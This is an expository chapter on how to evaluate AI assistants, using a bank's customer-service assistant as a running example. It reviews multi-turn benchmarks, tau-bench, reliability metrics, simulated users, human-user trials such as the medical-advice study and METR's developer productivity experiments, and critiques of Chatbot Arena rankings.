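To find out what an assistant does after freezing the wrong card, a bank needs a test that responds to the assistant's actions. The tester can have a second language model play the customer (a simulated user), connect the assistant to software that imitates the bank's systems, or both. Each output then affects the next input, so a mistake can grow as the conversation goes on, but the assistant can also notice and correct it.

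### A general description of interactive tests

*Interactive Benchmarks* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes such tests mathematically. At each step, the model receives the interaction so far and chooses an action, such as a question or a final answer. The environment returns a new observation. This continues until the model submits its answer or the steps run out. A static single-turn benchmark is the special case with only one step.

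If the task has a hidden right answer, the best model is the one that maximizes:

Probability that the final answer is right, subject to Σ c(aₜ) ≤ B

Here c(aₜ) is the cost of an action and B is the total budget. In a game there is no single right answer, so the model should instead maximize its expected total reward:

Expected value of Σ γᵗ⁻¹ × rₜ

The reward at step t is rₜ, and γ is a number, at most 1, that can make later rewards count for less. A disputed payment fits the first formula because it has a correct outcome and the customer will give up if asked too many questions.

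One of the paper's tests consists of 46 puzzles, each a short, strange story with a hidden explanation. Six models scored 0% when they had to explain the stories immediately, and between 4.3% and 30.4% when they had 20 rounds to ask yes-or-no questions or propose an explanation. The zeros are partly by design, because the researchers picked puzzles that can't be solved from the story alone. With so few puzzles, the best score has a margin of error of about 13 points. On another task, recreating a web page from a vague description, 20 rounds of feedback added less than four points to any model's score.

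Extra turns help in these tests because they give the model information it would otherwise lack, but they can hurt performance when the model could have received the same information all at once.

### One instruction split across several messages

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured that harm with about 600 instructions from existing benchmarks. The instructions cover six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving school math problems, describing tables and summarizing documents.

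The team split each instruction into pieces called shards. In one math problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the task is to find how long he needs to reach 60. The first shard contains only the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The other shards add that the fight is with his sister, that he can make 20 snowballs an hour, that he needs 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before it receives the shard about melting will give three hours, but the right answer is five.

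GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It sees all the shards and reveals at most one per turn, choosing the one that best fits the conversation and rewording it. Nobody tells the assistant that more details are coming. Whenever the assistant proposes a full answer, the software scores it, and the conversation ends when an answer is right or the shards run out.

As controls, each model also received two single-message versions: the original instruction and a bulleted list of all the shards. If splitting the instruction had lost information, scores would also fall on the bulleted list. The team tested 15 models ten times on each version of each instruction, which came to more than 200,000 simulated conversations and cost about $5,000.

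With the bulleted list, the models kept 95.1% of their original scores on average, so little information was lost. In the conversations they kept only 61%. The 39% loss is an average of relative losses, so a fall from 10 to 5 on a hard task counts as much as a fall from 90 to 45 on an easy one. The scoring favored the conversations. As Laban and colleagues (2026) explain in the conference version of the paper, the assistant could answer after every shard and got credit for its best attempt, while it had only one attempt in the single-message tests.

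### Good runs and bad runs

Each model did every task ten times, so the team could measure how well a model did in a good run separately from how much its runs varied. The team called the 90th percentile of the ten scores the model's aptitude, and the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles its unreliability. The table gives averages over the 15 models, calculated from the published figures.

| | Whole instruction at once | Split across turns |
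|---|---|---|
| Good run (90th percentile) | 76.2 | 64.5 |
| Bad run (10th percentile) | 52.7 | 14.6 |
| Unreliability (the gap) | 23.5 | 49.9 |

Aptitude fell by about 15%, but unreliability rose by 112%. Laban and colleagues concluded that the models mostly become less reliable in conversation and lose little of their ability.

The measure exaggerates this contrast on tasks where answers are either right or wrong. Suppose a model solves a problem in all ten runs when given the whole instruction, but in only five when given the shards. Its good run still scores 100 and its bad run falls from 100 to 0, so the entire loss counts as unreliability. Aptitude would hardly fall until the model failed nearly every time. The finding still matters to a bank, because two customers with the same problem can get very different help.

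Setting the temperature to 0 cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 points when the model received the whole instruction at once, but in conversation it stayed at around 30, even when the simulated user's temperature was also 0. A one-word difference early in a conversation can change the rest of it.

In a smaller test with 31 instructions, splitting each one across just two messages raised GPT-4o's unreliability from 19 to 49 points, and splitting them further made less difference. These instructions were longer than most, so models may be more reliable in two-message conversations about simpler requests.

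The loss also depends on the task. There was no loss in translating a document that arrived two sentences at a time, because a new sentence doesn't change the translation of the earlier ones. For the same reason, there may be no loss when a customer reports a few unrelated problems one after another. A disputed payment is more like the snowball problem, since one late detail, such as the customer's son having the card, can change the whole answer.

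### Newer models

The loss has shrunk, mainly in programming. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the loss was 33% when Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) directly compares an older model with newer ones on the same instructions. The older model, GPT-4o, lost 19.3 points on a 100-point scale, while Grok 4.5 lost 16.4 and GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7, a modest improvement over two years.

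*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 414 of Laban's tasks and found a much larger loss, with average accuracy falling from 91.7% to 55.4%. It left out the two writing tasks and scored only the assistant's final response, which is stricter than crediting its best attempt. The loss depends on the task, as the results for two recent models show.

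| Task | GPT-5.6 Luna, one message → several | Claude Sonnet 5, one message → several |
|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96% → 93% | 97% → 88% |
| School math | 95% → 77% | 95% → 65% |
| Database queries | 94% → 43% | 94% → 42% |
| Tool calls | 87% → 41% | 95% → 51% |

The database results look suspicious. Five models from four companies all got 45 or 46 of the 107 queries right in conversation, although their abilities differ. Something in the test, such as the way it scores the last reply, may make the other queries nearly impossible. The improvement in programming is easier to trust, and programming is also where developers have worked hardest on long exchanges with users. The newer models still did badly at calling tools, which is closer to what a bank's assistant does.

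### Why conversations go wrong

Laban and colleagues found that models propose full answers too early, make assumptions about missing details and then build on their own mistakes. The models also write long replies, which contain more assumptions. The two reasoning models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others, and their replies were 33% longer on average.

Li and colleagues tested whether a model's own earlier replies cause the trouble. They replayed each conversation with every earlier reply replaced by the word "Acknowledged" and let the model write the last one again. Average scores rose by only 2.7 points, but the effect varied widely by task. Scores for tool calls rose by 22 points, while those for programming fell by 13, presumably because the model lost useful code along with its mistakes.

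Customers also change their minds, which Laban's simulated user never does. In some of Chen and colleagues' conversations, the user suggests a change, such as buying two bags instead of four, and then rejects it. This doesn't change the right answer, yet accuracy was 8 points lower than in the ordinary split conversations. Even two harmless questions about a requirement lowered accuracy by 4 points. A bank should therefore test what its assistant does when a customer asks about freezing a card and then decides against it. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) also reports relative losses of up to about 30% when users revise their requests.

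Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the models are capable enough but misread what the user wants. The training results in *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) support this view. Small models trained to respond to a split instruction as they would to the whole one reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. Copying their own better answers could not have helped so much if the models had lacked the underlying skills.

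Software around the model can also help, though less. A program that repeated all the earlier details with each new message raised GPT-4o's average on four tasks from 59.1% to 65.3%, still far below the 93.0% it scored when given the whole instruction at once. Warning the model that details might arrive over several messages added only about one point.

### Conversations with a document search

An assistant that searches a bank's help pages can also fail because the customer's wording affects what the search finds. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) split 750 factual questions into clues and ran 1.5 million simulated conversations with ten models and seven search methods, plus a version without search. Answer quality fell by 11.7% on average when the search used all the user's messages so far, and by 16.3% when it used only the latest one. Unreliability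 rose by 47%, while the score in a good run fell by 1.9 points.

For some methods, the rewording caused most of the drop in score. With BM25, a standard keyword search, the score fell by 11.7 points when all the clues were in a single message, then recovered 5.2 points over several turns because the software could search again. With other methods, the assistant found the documents but didn't combine them properly. Even when every document needed was found in both the single-question and conversation versions, the conversation scored 11.6 points lower.

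The paper stresses that the search method with the best score on single questions also had the largest drop in conversation. It still came first in conversation, averaging 43.8 against 40.8 for the next best method. GPT-5.6 Luna also led in both settings. A bank that used the single-question results to choose a search method would have chosen well but overestimated how the method would perform in conversation.

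### τ-bench

So far the assistant has only had to produce an answer. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an agent (a model that can take actions through tools) can serve a customer while following a company's rules. The benchmark, from the company Sierra, has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The agent gets a written policy and about 15 tools for reading and changing a database of customers and orders. GPT-4 plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see.

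In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop's policy allows only one return or exchange per order. The customer will take whichever option saves more money but wants to know both amounts. To pass, the agent must process the bottle's return, refund the right card, change nothing else in the database and tell the customer both amounts.

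The software compares the final database with the correct one, so the agent's wording doesn't affect the result and no model judge is necessary. This works only because Yao and colleagues rewrote each customer's instructions until they allowed a single correct outcome. The comparison also misses some policy violations, so an agent that returned the bottle without first getting the customer's consent would still pass.

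GPT-4o was the best of the twelve models in 2024, completing 61.2% of the shop tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. The team examined 40 of its failures on the shop tasks and found that unclear instructions had caused four. In over half of the rest, the agent had entered a wrong detail or given the customer wrong information. In a quarter, it had misunderstood the rules or made a decision that broke them, and in about a fifth it had dealt with only part of the request.

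Removing the written policy lowered GPT-4o's score by 4.4 points on the shop tasks but by about 22 points on the airline tasks, whose rules are less obvious. The agent could therefore do well on the shop tasks mostly through common sense. A bank's rules on liability and identity checks are more like the airline's, so a high shop score would be weak evidence that an agent can follow the bank's rules.

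Later versions make the customer more active or more varied. In τ²-bench, described in *MUA-RL* (2025), the customer can also use tools, for example to change phone settings during a technical support call. τ²-bench adds 114 telecom tasks. *CAST* (2026) describes τ-trait, which has 218 tasks in four fields and gives the simulated customers different personalities.

### Success every time

Yao and colleagues also introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k independent attempts, averaged over tasks. If an agent makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the estimate is:

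pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Kelly and colleagues applied the same formula to each of their repeated exam questions, with n = 6 and k = 4. The opposite measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

If an agent has a 90% chance of success on every attempt, the probability of eight successes in a row is:

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

This 43% is the lowest possible pass^8 for an average success rate of 90%. An agent that always succeeds at nine tasks out of ten and never at the tenth has the same average, but its pass^8 is 90%. Both agents would fail the same number of customers, but the second would be much easier to manage because the bank could have its staff handle the one kind of request that the agent can't.

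GPT-4o succeeded on 61.2% of single attempts at the shop tasks, but its pass^8, the chance that it succeeds on all eight attempts at the same task, was just under 25%. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, pass^8 would have been only about 2% (0.612 to the power of 8), so it must have succeeded almost every time on some of them. These results are from 2024 and don't apply to today's models, but the same calculation works for any agent.

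The estimate for a single task is very rough. Nine successes in ten attempts give C(9, 8) / C(10, 8), or 20%, even if the true value is 43%, and ten successes give 100%. These errors average out only over many tasks.

### Reliability metrics for agents and HELM's seven

HELM scored models on seven qualities, and researchers now do something similar for agents. Rabanser and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Their formula for consistent outcomes is:

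Consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of successful attempts at a task. The result is 0 if the agent succeeds half the time, 0.64 if it succeeds 90% of the time, and 1 if it always succeeds or always fails. A bank must therefore read the result together with the success rate.

| Quality | In HELM | For agents |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Score for each answer | Share of tasks completed |
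| Calibration | Gap between the model's probabilities and its accuracy | Gap between the agent's stated confidence and its success rate |
| Robustness | Worst score on slightly altered text | Success rate when tools fail, divided by the normal rate |
| Efficiency | Estimated time per answer | Cost and time for the whole task |
| Harm | Share of toxic outputs | Share of runs that break no rule, such as a ban on exposing personal data |
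| Consistency | No separate metric | Agreement between repeated attempts |
| Severity | None | Heavier penalties for worse failures |

None of Rabanser's four groups of metrics directly measures fairness or bias, although τ-trait varies its customers partly to test fairness. A bank that replaced HELM's metrics with Rabanser's would learn more about failed tools but could miss that its assistant serves some groups of customers worse than others.

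The robustness formula can give a weak agent a higher score than a stronger one. An agent that completes 80% of tasks normally and 60% when tools fail scores 0.75, while one that completes 20% in both cases scores a perfect 1.

Cost matters more for agents than for single answers because a task can take dozens of steps, and each step sends the growing conversation back to the model. In τ-bench, GPT-4o cost $0.38 per shop task, and about 96% of that was for input text, mainly the long policy and the tool descriptions. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, run by researchers at Princeton University, lists agents' costs alongside their accuracy, so buyers can see whether a slightly better score is worth the price.

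Severity is the hardest quality to measure. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. Suppose assistant A fails in 500 of 10,000 chats and each failure costs the bank $2, or $1,000 in total. Assistant B fails in 200, but one of those failures sends $5,000 to a fraudster and the rest cost $2 each, for a total of about $5,400. B is the worse choice despite its higher success rate. A test with a few hundred tasks would probably never trigger the expensive failure, so the bank would have to design tasks to provoke it.

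### Tests that run each task once

*SQBench* (Sun, 2026) combines task completion with penalties for ten kinds of risk. It deducts 0.2 points for an unclear record of the work, 0.8 for made-up facts and 1 for an unauthorized action. The 220 tasks range from following simple instructions to producing documents for finance, healthcare, industry and public administration. The agent works with files and tools, without a simulated customer.

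Sun tested 27 model configurations. Kimi K3 had the best overall score in July 2026, with 60.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 57.6%. The average on the 60 industry tasks was only 18.5%. Of the 2,348 results that met all the functional requirements, 113 (4.8%) would have passed a test of the finished work alone but failed because of a risk such as a citation that nobody could check.

Any penalty means a fail, whatever its size, so the main ranking treats an unauthorized action the same as a poorly documented one. The most common problem was incompleteness, which affected about 60% of the 5,940 results.

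Each configuration did each task only once, so SQBench can't measure consistency, and small differences in score mean little. On the industry tasks, GLM-5.2 completed 17, Kimi K3 completed 16 and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 15. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 47.1% overall at its high reasoning setting and 36.8% at its maximum setting. More reasoning may have lowered its score, or the difference may be due to chance. Repeating the test a few times would help to tell which, but each repetition costs as much as the first run.

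### How well simulated users stand in for customers

Laban and colleagues read several hundred of their conversations and found errors by the simulated user or the scoring software in fewer than 5%. This shows that the simulation mostly followed its instructions, but not that real users behave like the simulated one. The simulated user always states its goal first, supplies every detail by the end and never gives up. The team therefore thinks performance losses in real conversations are probably larger.

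Losses in real conversations could also be smaller. When the assistant gives a wrong answer, Laban's simulated user moves on to the next detail, while a real customer might object or start again with a clearer message. The 39% figure is best read as a stress-test result, as the conference version describes it.

In τ-bench, the simulated customer sometimes accepted the agent's suggestion without checking it. In one conversation, it agreed to a lamp that did not match its instructions. Real customers do this too, but nobody knows whether they do it as often, and how often it happens affects the agent's score. Yao and colleagues also used a GPT-4 Turbo agent to refine the customers' instructions, which may have made the tasks easier or harder for similar models.

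Testers can avoid some of these problems by using messages from real people. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses real patients' questions and follow-ups. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. Some of the drop may occur because follow-up questions can be harder, regardless of the conversation. Still, the results suggest that the losses aren't just a product of simulated users.

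*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) replays real conversations to 16 models and checks each reply for faults such as flattery. The ranking from opening messages alone was fairly similar (correlation 0.73), though Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 fell from fifth and sixth place to 11th and 14th. A replay has the same weakness as a scripted test, because the person in the transcript can't answer the new model's questions.

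Tests with simulated users can answer such questions, but only within the tasks that someone has written. When a τ-bench task is run eight times, the wording of the conversation varies, but the customer, the order and the correct outcome stay the same. A new kind of fraud would be missing from all eight runs, just as it would be from a static test.

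## Studies with human users

In a study with human users, researchers have people do a task with a model and measure the joint result. People may leave out a detail, misread a good answer or know something the model doesn't, any of which affects the result. To find out whether the model helps, the researchers need a comparison group, usually people who do the same task without it.

### The companion study to HELM

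Mina Lee and colleagues, from the same Stanford center as HELM, begin *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* with three choices a tester must make. The tester can measure the final output or the whole process, take the view of an outsider or of the user, and score quality or preference (such as enjoyment). These choices give eight kinds of measure, and ordinary benchmarks use only one, an outsider's judgment of the output's quality. For a bank's assistant, the other seven would include how many messages a customer had to send and whether the customer would want to use the assistant again.

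The team tested four models on five tasks. In one task, 342 online workers answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the exam collection that HELM also uses. Each worker had help from one model on half the questions and no help on the rest. People got 69% right with OpenAI's text-davinci-001 and between 48% and 54% with the other three models.

In some subjects, the ranking of the models changed once people took part. On nutrition, OpenAI's small text-babbage-001 did worst alone, but the people who used it tied for the best result. On US foreign policy, AI21 Labs' J1-Jumbo did worst alone and OpenAI's davinci did best, yet people did better with J1-Jumbo than with davinci. Lee and colleagues note that such reversals were in the minority. Each subject also had only six questions, so different questions might have produced different reversals, or none.

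Another 350 workers spent half an hour on a crossword with a model's help. They rated text-davinci-001 the most helpful model on all five puzzles, but its users got significantly more letters right on only one and did significantly worse on another. The team suspects that workers found fluent, confident answers helpful even when they were wrong, such as text-babbage-001's answer that the United States had won the 2018 World Cup. A bank that surveys customers right after a chat could be misled in the same way, because customers may be very satisfied with a clear but wrong answer.

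Quality ratings also did not match preference in casual conversation. The 189 workers in that task rated text-davinci-001 best on most measures, but they were just as willing to keep talking to davinci, whose replies were more specific to what the workers had said. When a user mentioned having a cat, all five replies sampled from text-davinci-001 asked for the cat's name.

### Benchmark questions as conversations

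Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, ran a similar experiment with 396 MMLU questions instead of 30. They randomly assigned 650 online workers in the United States to either GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. Each worker answered three questions alone and nine with the chatbot, and earned ten cents for each right answer on top of a fixed fee. Workers could not paste questions into the chat, so they had to retype or rephrase them.

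The table shows the percentage of correct answers. "Together" covers the workers who went straight to the chatbot. Workers who first had to try each question themselves had similar results.

| Subject | Person alone | GPT-4o alone | Together | Person alone | Llama alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary math | 78 | 99 | 92 | 81 | 88 | 86 |
| High school math | 41 | 85 | 70 | 45 | 64 | 62 |
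| College math | 28 | 73 | 52 | 40 | 41 | 46 |
| Physics | 55 | 97 | 84 | 46 | 62 | 67 |
| Moral scenarios | 73 | 72 | 79 | 79 | 49 | 72 |

GPT-4o's average lead over Llama was 25 points when the models answered alone, 9 points when people went straight to the chatbot, and 5 points when people tried the question themselves before using the chatbot. GPT-4o's users still did at least as well as Llama's in every subject, so the benchmark identified the better model but greatly overstated its advantage for users. A bank might prefer the cheaper model if the difference for its customers were only five points.

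Part of the gap closed because people could correct the weaker model. On the moral scenarios, Llama alone was right 49% of the time, but its users already knew most of the answers and reached 72%. They scored 79% without it, though that difference may be due to chance. A bank's customers can't correct the model if only the bank knows why it blocked a card, so the gap between two models might shrink less there.

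The format of the static test mattered too. When the models had to reply with a single letter, as they do on HELM, their scores differed from those of people using them by an average of 21 points, compared with 10 points when the models could answer freely. Even with free answers, a model's accuracy on a particular question was a poor guide to how its users would do on it. The correlation was about 0.45, whereas Chang and colleagues would have expected roughly 0.9 if conversations worked like the benchmark.

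Only 34% of the conversations followed the pattern that a benchmark assumes, in which the user repeats the question almost exactly, the model answers and the user accepts the answer. The team also looked at questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly in all 50 attempts alone but that a user got wrong with its help. In those conversations, GPT-4o gave the right answer only 36% of the time. People had often asked a related question or left out a number the model needed. (These shares are approximate because GPT-4o itself classified the conversations.)

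On balance, the chatbots still improved people's answers. Among people who first answered alone, 54% of wrong answers became right after the conversation, and 10% of right answers became wrong. People using Llama were more accurate than Llama alone on 44% of the questions, compared with 15% for GPT-4o.

### The medical-advice trial

In ChatBench, people could see the full question and four possible answers, which a patient doesn't have. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of this harder case with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom.

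Three doctors wrote ten cases, such as a sudden severe headache caused by bleeding around the brain. They revised each case until they agreed on the right course of action, using a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the medical conditions that might be relevant.

Each participant received up to two cases at random and imagined being the patient. Three groups had to consult a model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which also searches the web). The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Everyone then chose a course of action and named the conditions behind the choice. The team collected 600 responses from each group.

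| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the whole case | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | Significantly more often than people using the models | No significant difference from people using the models |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people using a model. The trial shows that the models were no better than what people already had, which is the comparison that matters to a health service deciding whether to offer a chatbot. It doesn't show that the models are worse than no help at all, because the control group could use the web.

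### Where the exchange broke down

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for relevant conditions to find where the loss occurred. The models' replies included at least one in 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model. About 26 points of the fall from 94.9% therefore came from conversations in which no relevant condition appeared. At least another 34 points came from conversations in which one appeared but the person's answer did not include it.

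Some of this second loss comes from the scoring, which favors long answers because an answer counted as right if any condition in it matched the doctors' list. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, while people named only 1.33. But people also did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Only 34.0% of the models' suggestions were right, compared with 38.7% of the conditions people named.

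The researchers also read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information that the model needed, and only seven of those users supplied more later. The models also made mistakes, such as recommending Australia's emergency number. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

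A bank could check for both problems in its own trials. If customers leave out details, the assistant should ask more questions. If they overlook the right advice, it should offer fewer options or state the most important one first. The bank couldn't tell which problem to fix if it measured only how many customers got help.

### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

Before launching a medical chatbot, a company would probably test it on exam questions. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing exam questions, covering the same conditions as their ten cases. The models usually scored at least 60%, the pass mark for human candidates. But a model's score had almost no relation to how well people using it did on the matching case. In several instances, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of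 its users gave the right answer.

The other candidate was simulated patients, played by GPT-4o in 300 conversations, ten for each combination of case and model. GPT-4o named relevant conditions much more often than real people did, though less often than the models given the whole case. Its choices of action were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten simulated patients chose correctly or none did.

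When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one case than on another, real people scored only two or three points higher at choosing a course of action. For naming conditions, simulated and real scores had no visible relationship. Each estimate rests on only ten cases, so the margins of error are wide and a moderate relationship remains possible. Simulated users may also improve with better data, since Chang and colleagues made their simulated user more accurate by training it on real conversations.

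### Experienced programmers

The best-known user trial in programming compared tasks instead of groups of people. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe an experiment by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks from large open-source projects on which they had worked for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip then decided, task by task, whether they could use AI tools. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The outcome was the change in working time:

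Change = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer. Before starting, the developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Outside experts in economics had predicted a 39% cut, and those in machine learning a 38% cut. Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

Programming benchmarks had also suggested that the tools would help. Becker and colleagues had early evidence that an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution for these projects, but that it left out documentation and important tests or broke the style rules. A benchmark that only checks whether the code works could pass such a solution, but the project's reviewers would send it back. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time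 reviewing and cleaning up its output. They also knew their projects so well that the AI had little to add.

AI had already saved time in other settings. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers a complex programming task and estimated that AI shortened it by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. The two results are compatible because an assigned task gives developers less chance to benefit from years of experience with the code.

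### METR's later results

The 19% slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025 and no longer represents the current state. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report a second experiment that began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more).

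METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers declined to take part because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI.

An experiment can miss most of AI's benefit if developers withhold tasks that AI would speed up. Suppose a developer has 100 one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for 40 of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 20%. If the developer withholds 30 of those 40, AI speeds up only 10 of the remaining 70 tasks, and the measured saving is 5 hours in 70, or 7%.

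An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), fits this explanation. It estimated a 6% speedup overall but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The first trial may have had a milder form of the problem. One of its participants, quoted in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, also withheld important or daunting tasks, and warned that citing the result three months later would be a mistake.

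Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people's own estimates. In May 2026, respondents to a METR survey reported working three times as fast with AI, at the median, and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value. These reports are weak evidence of the size of AI's effect, because the developers in the first trial had misjudged it by about 39 percentage points. METR's staff, who knew about that finding, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

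METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to work without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a model-training program, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. The pilot covered only one task, though, and can't show how either model compares with no AI.

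*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) examined the records of 718 companies and found that faster work on a task also may not lead to more finished software.

### Votes between anonymous answers

Preference arenas collect judgments from many more people than a trial can. On Chatbot Arena, the best-known one, a visitor types any prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site has no answer key and no fixed list of questions for a model to memorize.

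The site converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired contests:

Probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

A model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the votes. Unlike HELM's mean win rate, the rating formula accounts for opponents' strength, so a win over a weak model raises the rating less. *On the Workflows and Smells of Leaderboard Operations (LBOps)* (2024) reports that a model's default rank was one plus the number of models that were statistically better. If the three highest-rated models were too close to tell apart, all three would rank first.

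*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that arenas measure how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical questions, rather than how well models do in long tasks with serious consequences. The crossword study supports part of this, since its participants preferred a model that often didn't help them. An arena user who asks why a bank might decline a card can judge whether the answer is clear and polite but may not know whether it is true. Votes are therefore good evidence of clarity but poor evidence of accuracy. Clarity still matters to a bank, because customers may ignore correct advice that they don't understand.

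*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh and colleagues, separately argues that the arena's rules favored some companies. Some developers privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. The arena also showed closed models to voters more often than open ones and removed fewer of them, so the developers of closed models collected more data on what voters like. Singh and colleagues argue that developers could then tune their models to the arena without improving them in general.

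Private testing can raise a rating by luck alone. If a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model, and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 15 points too high on average. New votes after the release would correct this error, but they wouldn't remove an advantage gained by tuning the model to voters' tastes.

The arena's operators rejected the charge of unfairness, replying that any developer could submit as many versions as it wanted and that a company that tested more wasn't treating one that tested less unfairly. This addresses the complaint about access to private testing but not the one about inflated scores, and the rule still helps a company with twenty versions to test more than a university with one. Singh and colleagues suggest that the problems may have built up gradually through design choices and concessions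 to large providers, and they don't accuse the operators of planning them. They sent the operators their recommendations before publishing.

### Cost, speed and realism

Adam Mahdi, the senior author of the medical trial, said in a University of Oxford statement that AI systems need testing with real users, just as new medicines need clinical trials. The comparison is fair for safety, but a medicine stays the same after its trial. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and published in February 2026, when much newer models were available. They expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but don't know whether patients would benefit. The trial's percentages are therefore out of date for current chatbots, but its method for finding where performance is lost can be reused on any model.

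Ordinary participants are fairly cheap. The medical trial paid each person £2.25, or about £2,900 in total, roughly £1.20 per response. Each of Laban's simulated conversations cost far less, about 2.5 cents. Experts are much more expensive. At $150 an hour, the roughly 490 hours of work in METR's first trial would cost about $74,000, and the result still had an interval 37 points wide.

The number of test cases limits what a study can show, however many people take part. Another thousand participants in the medical trial would have made the results for its ten cases more precise, but wouldn't have shown how people do on other cases. All ten involved fairly common conditions, and people may do better or worse with a chatbot when the illness is rare.

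Researchers also have to decide whether to assign tasks or let participants bring their own. Assigned tasks give everyone the same problem, but participants may not care about it. People in the medical trial weren't ill, and those in ChatBench had no personal reason to want the answers. When participants bring their own work, as in METR's first two trials, the tasks are real, but participants can keep some of them out of the experiment.

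A bank has an advantage over most researchers because its customers arrive with real problems. It could randomly assign half of them to the new assistant and half to the old service. It would need about 1,500 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 65% in the share of problems solved. A large bank may get that many in a day, but would have to wait longer to learn whether the problems stayed solved.

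## Evidence from systems in use

A bank can gather evidence from a system in use by randomly assigning customers to its new assistant or its old service. It can gather more from complaints, the assistant's logs and records of what happened to each customer afterwards. It can also test a new version on old chats before any customer sees it.

| Method | What it can show | Who or what it leaves out |
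|---|---|---|
| Live comparison: random groups of users get different versions | The effect of a change on whatever the company measures | Harms that nobody measures, rare harms, and effects that appear after the test ends |
| Monitoring: regular checks on the running system and its traffic | Sudden changes in errors, delays or complaints | Customers who have given up, and chats that staff may not read |
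| Replay: a new version answers old requests | How the new version would reply to real people | New kinds of users, and how users react to the new replies |
| Incident reports: accounts of particular failures | That a failure can happen, and often how | People who didn't notice the failure or didn't report it |
| Outcome records: refunds, repeat calls, finished work | Whether problems were solved | People whose results nobody recorded, and what would have happened without the system |

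### An update that users liked

Random assignment makes a live comparison, or A/B test, fair, but the company also has to compare the right things.

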